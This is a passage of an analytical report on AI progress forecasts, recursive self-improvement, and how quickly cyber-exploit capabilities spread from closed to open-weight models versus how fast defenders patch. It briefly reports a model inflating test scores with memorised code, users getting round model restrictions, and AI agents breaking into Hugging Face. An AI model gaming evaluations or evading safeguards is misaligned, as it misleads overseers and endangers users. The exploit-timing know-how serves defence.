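A curve through two points gives only crude estimates, and the 80% figures extend it to much shorter tasks than the success rates cover. But the pattern makes sense because OpenAI's agents improved a lot at long tasks they had usually failed, and much less in their reliability on short ones. Progress is roughly as fast as METR reports when measured at 50% reliability, but close to stagnant at 80%.

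Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which means 20 months at METR's recent pace or nearly eight years at the slow rate in the table. Naam is right that AI is much less dependable in real laboratories than on tests. But his argument is a better reason to doubt that AI will soon run a research programme alone than it is for defenders to relax. Long projects fail if too many of their steps fail, but an attacker who can discard failed attempts still benefits from the faster trend.

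### Whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. In the fastest version, people would no longer be involved. Recursive self-improvement would affect *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability in important work to far beyond it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict as much progress within months as the current rate would produce in many years.

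The argument for a *software intelligence explosion* assumes that the number of chips stays the same and only the software improves. If AI does all the research and its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. But good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

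Economists summarise this in one number, r. If each doubling of the total research ever done produces r doublings of software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes this much time compared with the one before:

> 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and progress is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. The effect is easier to see with an example in which the first doubling takes four months:

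| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 33 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 16 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 9 months |

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle estimate of 1.2. The two ends of that range give nine months and 33 years, so current estimates of r are too uncertain to show how long a government has. They also allowed r to fall as software approached its physical limits. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

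The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if small experiments are good enough, but much less well if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the leading models, because those models keep growing.

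*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) examines this question using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, research labour could substitute for computing, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. The result reversed when the model assumed that useful experiments had to grow with the leading models. The answer therefore depends on how large useful experiments need to be, which AI companies know much better than anyone else.

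METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks. A survey of OpenAI's researchers provides a weaker hint. Asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Researchers who thought chips were the only real constraint would not offer so much computing.

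None of this shows that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. The condition on r applies once AI does all the research, and people still direct the research at both companies. A company could work twice as fast with AI assistants and then stay at that speed. The worry is that models might take over the remaining steps one by one, which would make today's speed-up an early stage of self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

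### Forecasts of much more capable AI

METR's report led several forecasters to bring forward their dates for AI milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, its forecasters all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes one of them, Eli Lifland, as moving his median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

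Lifland and his colleagues say the METR report influenced this change more than any other single factor. Moving a forecast by three years seems excessive when the reason is one uncertain estimate based mostly on secret evidence, unless the other evidence already pointed that way. Mowshowitz thinks it did, and that people should have revised their views months earlier because of what the companies were reporting. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

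The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had collected much more cautious views a year earlier. Its expert panel considered several scenarios for the end of 2030 and, on average, gave a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks, outperform any software engineer, write prize-worthy novels and independently develop new cures for cancer. The panel gave a 28% chance to slow progress, in which AI would remain a useful assistant.

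These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. The institute's rapid scenario includes cures, which require slow physical work even if a model identifies them immediately. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company while hospitals and most offices carried on as before. The panel also answered before Mythos Preview and before anyone outside Anthropic had seen signs of a doubled pace. But the forecasts still disagree, because automating all white-collar work before 2028 would satisfy much of the rapid scenario three years early.

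For defences, the narrower milestone of an AI that takes over a developer's research may matter more. It would first create a risk of loss of control in the developer's own laboratory, where there is no diffusion lag to provide extra time. If such an AI arrived in the middle of 2027, a safeguard that took a year to build would be finished too late if work on it began in November 2026. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore of RAND says that the time to prepare is now. Mowshowitz agrees, but warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027. For example, a company that stopped all its other safety work to prepare for that year could be worse protected in 2030.

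## How much warning there is before a dangerous capability spreads

Developers and government institutes test models for specific dangerous skills to help estimate when particular threats will arrive. A hospital, for example, can't work out when criminals will be able to break into its network from a forecast that AI will take over research in 2027. Rising test scores may show that the leading models will soon have a capability, which gives defenders time to prepare if they act on the warning. Later tests on open-weight models show how far the capability has spread.

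### What a test can show in advance

Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag problems, in which a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 27% of such problems in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI then warned that some upcoming models might eventually help with complex intrusions and with *zero-day* exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

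Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months after the November result, so the test could have given at most about five months' warning. OpenAI used some of that time to prepare safeguards and a programme for trusted users. But the warning didn't include a date or a likely target, and a water company could have learned little from it except to improve its basic security.

Tests that give partial credit can provide earlier warning. In ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, a model receives a flawed version of the engine along with the fix and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for 16 kinds of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. UK AISI and CAISI found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the final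 stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Counting only complete exploits would therefore have shown no progress among open-weight models in July. GLM-5.3 arrived a month later and built complete exploits.

The security firm Irregular has a harder test made up of simulated attacks with many stages. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025, but closed models (those whose parameters are private) began to complete scenarios within a few months. A score of zero can't show how close a model is to succeeding.

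The amount of warning also depends on the safety margin and on how often somebody runs the test. Suppose a developer raises the alarm when its models reach 1/k of the dangerous level, capability doubles every T months, and the developer notices i months after the models pass the alarm level. If defenders start work at once:

> warning time = T × log₂(k) − i

If the alarm is set at a quarter of the dangerous level and capability doubles every four months, defenders get eight months of warning if the developer notices immediately, and four if the developer takes four months to run the next test. These figures assume smooth progress. A new version four times as capable as the last can pass the alarm and the dangerous level at once, leaving no warning.

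### How tests fail as warnings

A test becomes *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, and after that it can't distinguish between them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview the same nine tests. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one set of mathematics problems and Mythos Preview 95%, but on rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored only 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. An official who saw only the mathematics scores might have concluded that the lag had disappeared. METR's time horizons have a similar problem above 16 hours.

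Memory can also inflate a score. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. The model had probably seen much of the original code in training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. In some of these runs, memory only supported a finding the model had already reached. Even so, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can find flaws in software it has never seen, and cutting off its internet access doesn't stop it from using remembered code.

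Other errors make a model look weaker than it is. A refusal doesn't show whether a model could do the task, so CAISI switches off the filters around closed models before measuring their skills. A model may also do better with more attempts or better tools than the testers gave it. An attacker who finds a better set-up may therefore succeed with a model that scored poorly in testing.

Even a good test gives little warning of a jump in capability between model versions. AISI has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, and it counts the jumps to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest it has seen.

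Human forecasters haven't reliably given early warning of AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, subject experts gave about a 9% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, gave about 2%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported reaching that standard in July 2025. This miss alone could be chance, but both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI tests. Mathematics is not a dangerous capability, but a government that relied on similarly low forecasts of AI's hacking ability could easily have started work on its defences too late.

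Some tests come too late. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's parameters on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, so anyone could have been using the model for three weeks by then. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the parameters, which is enough time to warn people but not to build much of a defence.

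### Measuring the diffusion lag for cyber skills

In July 2026, AISI published the most detailed measurement of the lag between closed and open-weight models. It looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well as two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI first used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out how a program functions without its source code. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 for somebody with one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The result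 for the hardest level is the least certain because it has only eight tasks, so one task can change a model's score by 12.5 percentage points.

Next, AISI placed the models inside simulated networks. The main one imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even at release.

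AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the test doesn't show which. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-defended company.

From these results AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from between six and ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open-weight models could do, since it made no special effort to get the best from them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the April jumps as quickly.

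Price may matter as much as the lag. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running a downloaded copy may differ.

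If a model is cheap to run, an attacker can make up for its poor reliability by trying many times. A model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, if the attempts are independent. At V4-Pro's price, 22 attempts would cost about $26, less than a third of the cost of a single run with Opus. V4-Pro can't yet complete the simulated attack, and in a real network 22 attempts would give defenders many chances to notice. But once a model that cheap reaches a 10% success rate, its poor reliability will do little to protect organisations that don't monitor their networks.

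### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements mostly fall in or near the same range:

| What the testers measured | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow cyber tasks (UK) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| 70 narrow cyber tasks (UK) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated networks (UK) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber skills (US) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (US) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
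| General capability index | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber capability index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cyber skills (US) | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by an average of four months in general capability, or eight points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about seven points. So the general lag stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the lag on AISI's cyber tests shrank. The lag also varies between skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it is about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

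The method of calculation explains some of the variation. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is how much later the open-weight model came out. By this method GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, was 3.4 months behind. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 at the time, and the method can't show how long open-weight models will take to reach that score.

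A jump in capability makes this limitation more serious. If the best closed model scores 40 in January and the next one scores 60 in April, an open-weight model that scores 45 in June is only two months behind, because no closed model had reached 45 before April. But the same April release also reached 60, and an open-weight model might take a year to match that. Defenders can therefore infer little from a short lag at the lower levels of a jump about how long the higher levels will take to spread.

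### Reasons the true lag may be shorter

These estimates measure the time between one developer's release and another's, but a capability can also spread in other ways. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor, partly by guessing where the model was located online. According to Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster*, Anthropic was investigating and nobody had verified the claim. The group reportedly wanted only to play with new models. If the report was right, the lag for this group was close to zero. Anthropic could at least have cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible if someone had stolen the model's parameters.

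Better tools can also give an existing model new abilities. The security company Aisle claimed in June 2026 that its AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells security software, so that claim needs independent confirmation. But if better tools alone can improve a model this much, institutes that test every model with the same standard tools may miss the new abilities.

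### Reasons it may be longer

Most attacks require more than the skills tested by AISI's narrow tasks, and open-weight models are further behind on long sequences of steps. On the same 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in July, while the best American models reached 28.5.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train them on similar problems. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But when CAISI ran its own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

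Some developers may depend on *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggests that it could explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyber exploits. This is plausible because a closed model that refuses to write exploits provides few examples to copy. If so, restricting access to closed models would lengthen the lag for cyber skills in particular. However, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and a developer that can do that depends less on other models' answers.

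Criminals also take time to learn how to use a new model. After GLM-5.2 came out, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get round its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that much of the AI-written malware that researchers had seen wasn't very good, and that few attackers yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale. I am reluctant to count on this delay, because better models take less skill to use.

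### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During those weeks, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the period as a safety evaluation with these partners. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work.

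This adds half a month of policy delay to the timing condition. That would have helped a software company that needed ten more days to finish a fix, but it would have made little difference to a hospital with a year of work ahead. The added safeguards probably didn't protect people for much longer than the delay itself, since Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

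Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects. It also argued that small security teams should have the tools that a few closed developers reserve for chosen partners. An incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, gives this argument some support. When OpenAI's agents broke into the site, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because the leading American models declined to help.

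How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview depends on the task. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that the two were close on Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash produced no working exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but worse than both at exploiting them. It did much worse on Irregular's long attacks, failing most of them.

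The lag after Mythos Preview was therefore about four months for building exploits from known flaws. A planner in April 2026 who knew only AISI's figures for 2025 would have expected an equivalent open-weight model between October 2026 and February 2027, two to six months later than GLM-5.3 arrived. The newer range of four to seven months would have been more accurate, but AISI didn't publish it until July, a month before GLM-5.3's release.

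### How to tell whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's two ranges don't establish a trend, because they overlap and the newer one comes from only two open-weight models. To establish one, AISI would have to give every leading open-weight model the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts, and publish the uncertainty in each estimate. The tasks would have to include some that today's best models still fail, or models would score near the maximum after the next jump in capability.

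Attackers and companies need different levels of reliability, so a single lag isn't enough. Institutes could report one lag for the first success and another for success in most attempts. On AISI's 32-step network, the first lag had ended by July 2026, when Kimi K3 first completed the attack, but the second continued because Kimi K3 still failed in most attempts. Institutes should also report costs, because an unreliable model can become useful if its price falls.

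Governments also need to know when criminals begin to use a capability, and they can't learn this by testing models. Security companies could record the time between an open-weight model's release and its first confirmed use in an attack. They already have some cases. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. If that time gets shorter from one model to the next, criminals are learning faster and defenders are losing the extra time that Baker described.

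There is no comparable estimate for biology of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. To produce one, institutes would have to compare the two in trials where novices do laboratory work, and these trials are much slower than computer tests.

The next useful measurement of the lag in cybersecurity may come soon. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said that the company will probably have an open-weight rival to Claude Fable by the end of 2026. If Z.ai publishes one by then and independent tests confirm that it matches Fable, the lag will have been about six months or less.

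## Cyber defence in 2026: finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes

The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured helps defenders only if they can make use of it. Anthropic gave a group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 ended at the end of August. For about 20 weeks, those defenders could search for software flaws with a model that had no open-weight equal. This is the best available evidence on how much a head start helps, but it is imperfect because both sides already had weaker models and most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which ran the programme.

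### From a flaw to an installed fix

After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm that it is real, write a fix, release it and get users to install it. These steps take very different amounts of time. When Anthropic first used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model reported a memory error after 20 minutes. One researcher then reproduced the flaw on a separate machine, and two colleagues checked it again before they filed a report with Mozilla.

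They took that trouble because a false report wastes the time of *maintainers*, the people who look after a program's code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem", but a maintainer needs much longer to answer the report. Until a few months earlier, most AI-written reports to open-source projects were worthless.

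Installation can be slow even when the fix is free. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the worm, writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that it spread to between 3 and 16 million computers.

The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. Each fix a developer publishes opens another patch gap, and attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. If finding flaws faster leads a developer to publish hundreds of fixes in a month, attackers get hundreds of clues, and users are safer only if they install the updates quickly.

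### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

The first organisations with access to Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). After a month, about 50 partners had access. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws in its systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

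Partners mostly keep quiet about their own repairs, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software that it scans itself. An earlier version of the count survives in a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table combines the two with the May figure for candidates from Help Net Security:

| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
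|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Many of the November reports were recent, so maintainers could hardly have dealt with all of them. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that group after more than five months. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers completed about 23 fixes a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic stopped searching. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken and maintainers reasonably leave some flaws unfixed.

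Anthropic identifies human review as the slowest step. It employs six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw and judge its severity. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after this review, partly because nobody had the capacity to send more. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly, without the independent check.

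Sending maintainers unchecked reports avoids the wait for checking but adds to the backlog of flaws they have to deal with. In May, Techzine reported that a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to fix, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. That average can only include flaws that had been fixed. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, another 827 had yet to be reported.

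A much harsher assessment by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings instead of its headline total. The ledger gained 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, so it may be out of date, but nothing in either source explains the whole difference. Even by the headline total, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed.

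Garrity also doubts how many of the findings matter. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck tallied the 34 that were published. Of these, the curl project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. It therefore rejected about three quarters of the reports it had assessed, whereas Anthropic's outside firms reject about 6%.

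This is partly because the curl reports came through OSS Scanner, a service that sends maintainers findings that no human has reviewed. The firms also count a finding as valid even if a maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code, and this makes their figure look better. Stenberg's experience covers only one project, but it shows that a programme meant to help maintainers can give them more work.

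In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that maintainers will get less notice before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Anthropic had given them 90 days. For reports sent from January 2027, it will give them 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 if it isn't. Anthropic says that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so flaws that once stayed secret for months may no longer do so. Some serious reports had already passed the old deadline, and Anthropic gave those maintainers another 30 days before publishing.

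A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers would soon find the flaw anyway, because secrecy would protect users only briefly and publication warns them. But if the maintainer hasn't finished a fix by the deadline, publishing the flaw also reveals it to attackers before users can patch it. Anthropic will often supply a proposed fix with the report, and it allows more time for systems such as critical infrastructure. The backlog is still a good reason to doubt that 30 days will be enough for small projects.

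### What Mozilla managed with Firefox

Mozilla got much further, fixing 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 60 to 70 in both February and March and 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic's earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. The rest of April's fixes came from other releases, Mozilla's own methods and outside researchers. One flaw that Mozilla later described had been in the browser for 15 years, and another for 20.

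The Firefox team had tried searching its code with older models such as GPT-4, but got too many false alarms. It made progress after it let a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard any that it could not reproduce. Engineers built this system on their existing automated testing infrastructure and ran many copies at once, each searching a single file. They also had to remove duplicates, rank the findings and get each fix into a release.

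Mozilla did all this with the publicly available Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos Preview, and switching to the better model was then trivial. This is a good example of using warning time without knowing exactly what is coming, because the team prepared the slow parts of the work and waited only for the model. Mozilla went from Anthropic's first reports in February to 423 fixes in April, well within the 20-week head start for the flaws it had found.

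Mozilla also had advantages that few projects share. Over 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions long days over several months. It knew its own software, had a team responsible for security and could ship updates without asking anyone's permission. A library that two volunteers maintain in the evenings might receive fewer reports, but they would still have to read, fix and test every one. Mozilla's two months are a reasonable estimate of the lead time for a strong software company, but far too optimistic for a small project.

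### How fast attackers can use a fix

Turning a fix into an exploit used to take skilled people several weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which this took a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws. In their own study, published in June 2026, they gave six Anthropic models the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without internet access or the private reports behind the fixes. To show that they had found the right flaw, the models first had to crash the old version without affecting the repaired one.

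Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18. It took 12 minutes to complete the first, 40 minutes to complete 13 and about three hours to complete all 14. Opus 4.5 succeeded on two and Opus 4.8 on 11. The researchers then asked for working exploits. Mythos Preview built its first in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 built two. However, the researchers tested the engine on its own, so an attacker would still have to break out of the browser's *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer.

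The researchers repeated the work on 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, which was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. For eight of them, it then built a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models managed that. An attacker must already have some access to the computer to use these exploits, so they are one part of a break-in.

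Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control through one of them. An organisation that uses the ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be judging risk by how hard it used to be for people to exploit such flaws.

Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic and switched off its models' safeguards, so their results describe what an attacker could do with an unprotected model. In June, criminals had no unprotected model that good. By autumn they could download GLM-5.3, which Ament, Edelman and Barry tested on a complete browser, Firefox, in an experiment for Epoch AI. According to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model worked from fixes that users did not yet have and succeeded against all six releases between 17 September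 and 26 October. It took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack.

In every case the model also had to rediscover an unpublished flaw that let it escape the sandbox. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) rightly cautions that the researchers had set up the conditions in advance, so not every user could repeat the attack.

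The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000, roughly 100 times the cost of a success against Firefox. That is encouraging for people with an up-to-date copy of Chrome, but a better model might still succeed. People who update late also remain exposed to flaws that are already public. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about one recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

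### How long installation takes

Defenders' schedules date from when attackers needed weeks. The table sets the two side by side:

| Attack or defence | Time |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's first exploit from a Firefox fix | Just under 1 hour |
| Eight exploits from Firefox fixes | About 12 hours |
| GLM-5.3's attack on the whole browser | 12–48 hours |
| Windows Autopatch offers an update to 90% of a company's enrolled devices | 7 days |
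| Windows Autopatch forces a restart | 11 days |
| Maintainers fix a serious flaw, on average | 2 weeks |
| A public Firefox fix reaches a release, early 2026 median | 19 days |

Xiao and colleagues think Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, is on the faster side of current practice. Many companies take weeks or months to install updates. Medical devices and industrial control systems can take even longer, because their operators may have to wait for a fixed maintenance period or for the manufacturer.

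Official deadlines are no faster. In 2021, America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws that it knew attackers were using. An agency that took the full two weeks could be exposed for about 12 days after a model like GLM-5.3 had finished its work. The two weeks also began only after CISA had learned of an attack, whereas a model can start as soon as a fix becomes visible.

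Mozilla now publishes small updates about once a week instead of once a month. This removes most of the old delay, but GLM-5.3 still beat six releases that came out at roughly weekly intervals. To close the gap, Mozilla would have to ship each fix within half a day or keep it out of public view until release. Hiding fixes would be awkward for an open-source project that develops in public. Epoch AI recommends shortening the delay and, if an attacker could combine several flaws, publishing their fixes at different times.

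The slowest step therefore depends on whose software it is. Many open-source projects are slowest at confirming and fixing flaws, a well-staffed developer such as Mozilla at getting finished fixes to users, and a hospital probably at installing them. A model that is better at finding flaws doesn't directly speed up any of these steps, although models can help write fixes. Anthropic's Claude Security, built on the less capable Opus 4.7, helped companies fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November, presumably because the companies were repairing their own code.

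### Whether more searching favours attackers or defenders

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort, as they would if both got better AI. They argued that for software, the extra effort may help attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search a little, attackers are likely to find flaws that defenders missed, but when both search very thoroughly, defenders find nearly everything and attackers have little left to use. This argument depends on the number of flaws being finite.

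A simple version shows how much also depends on fixing them. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that each side independently finds a share p of them, and that defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find and get those fixes installed. Attackers can then use:

> usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − f × p)

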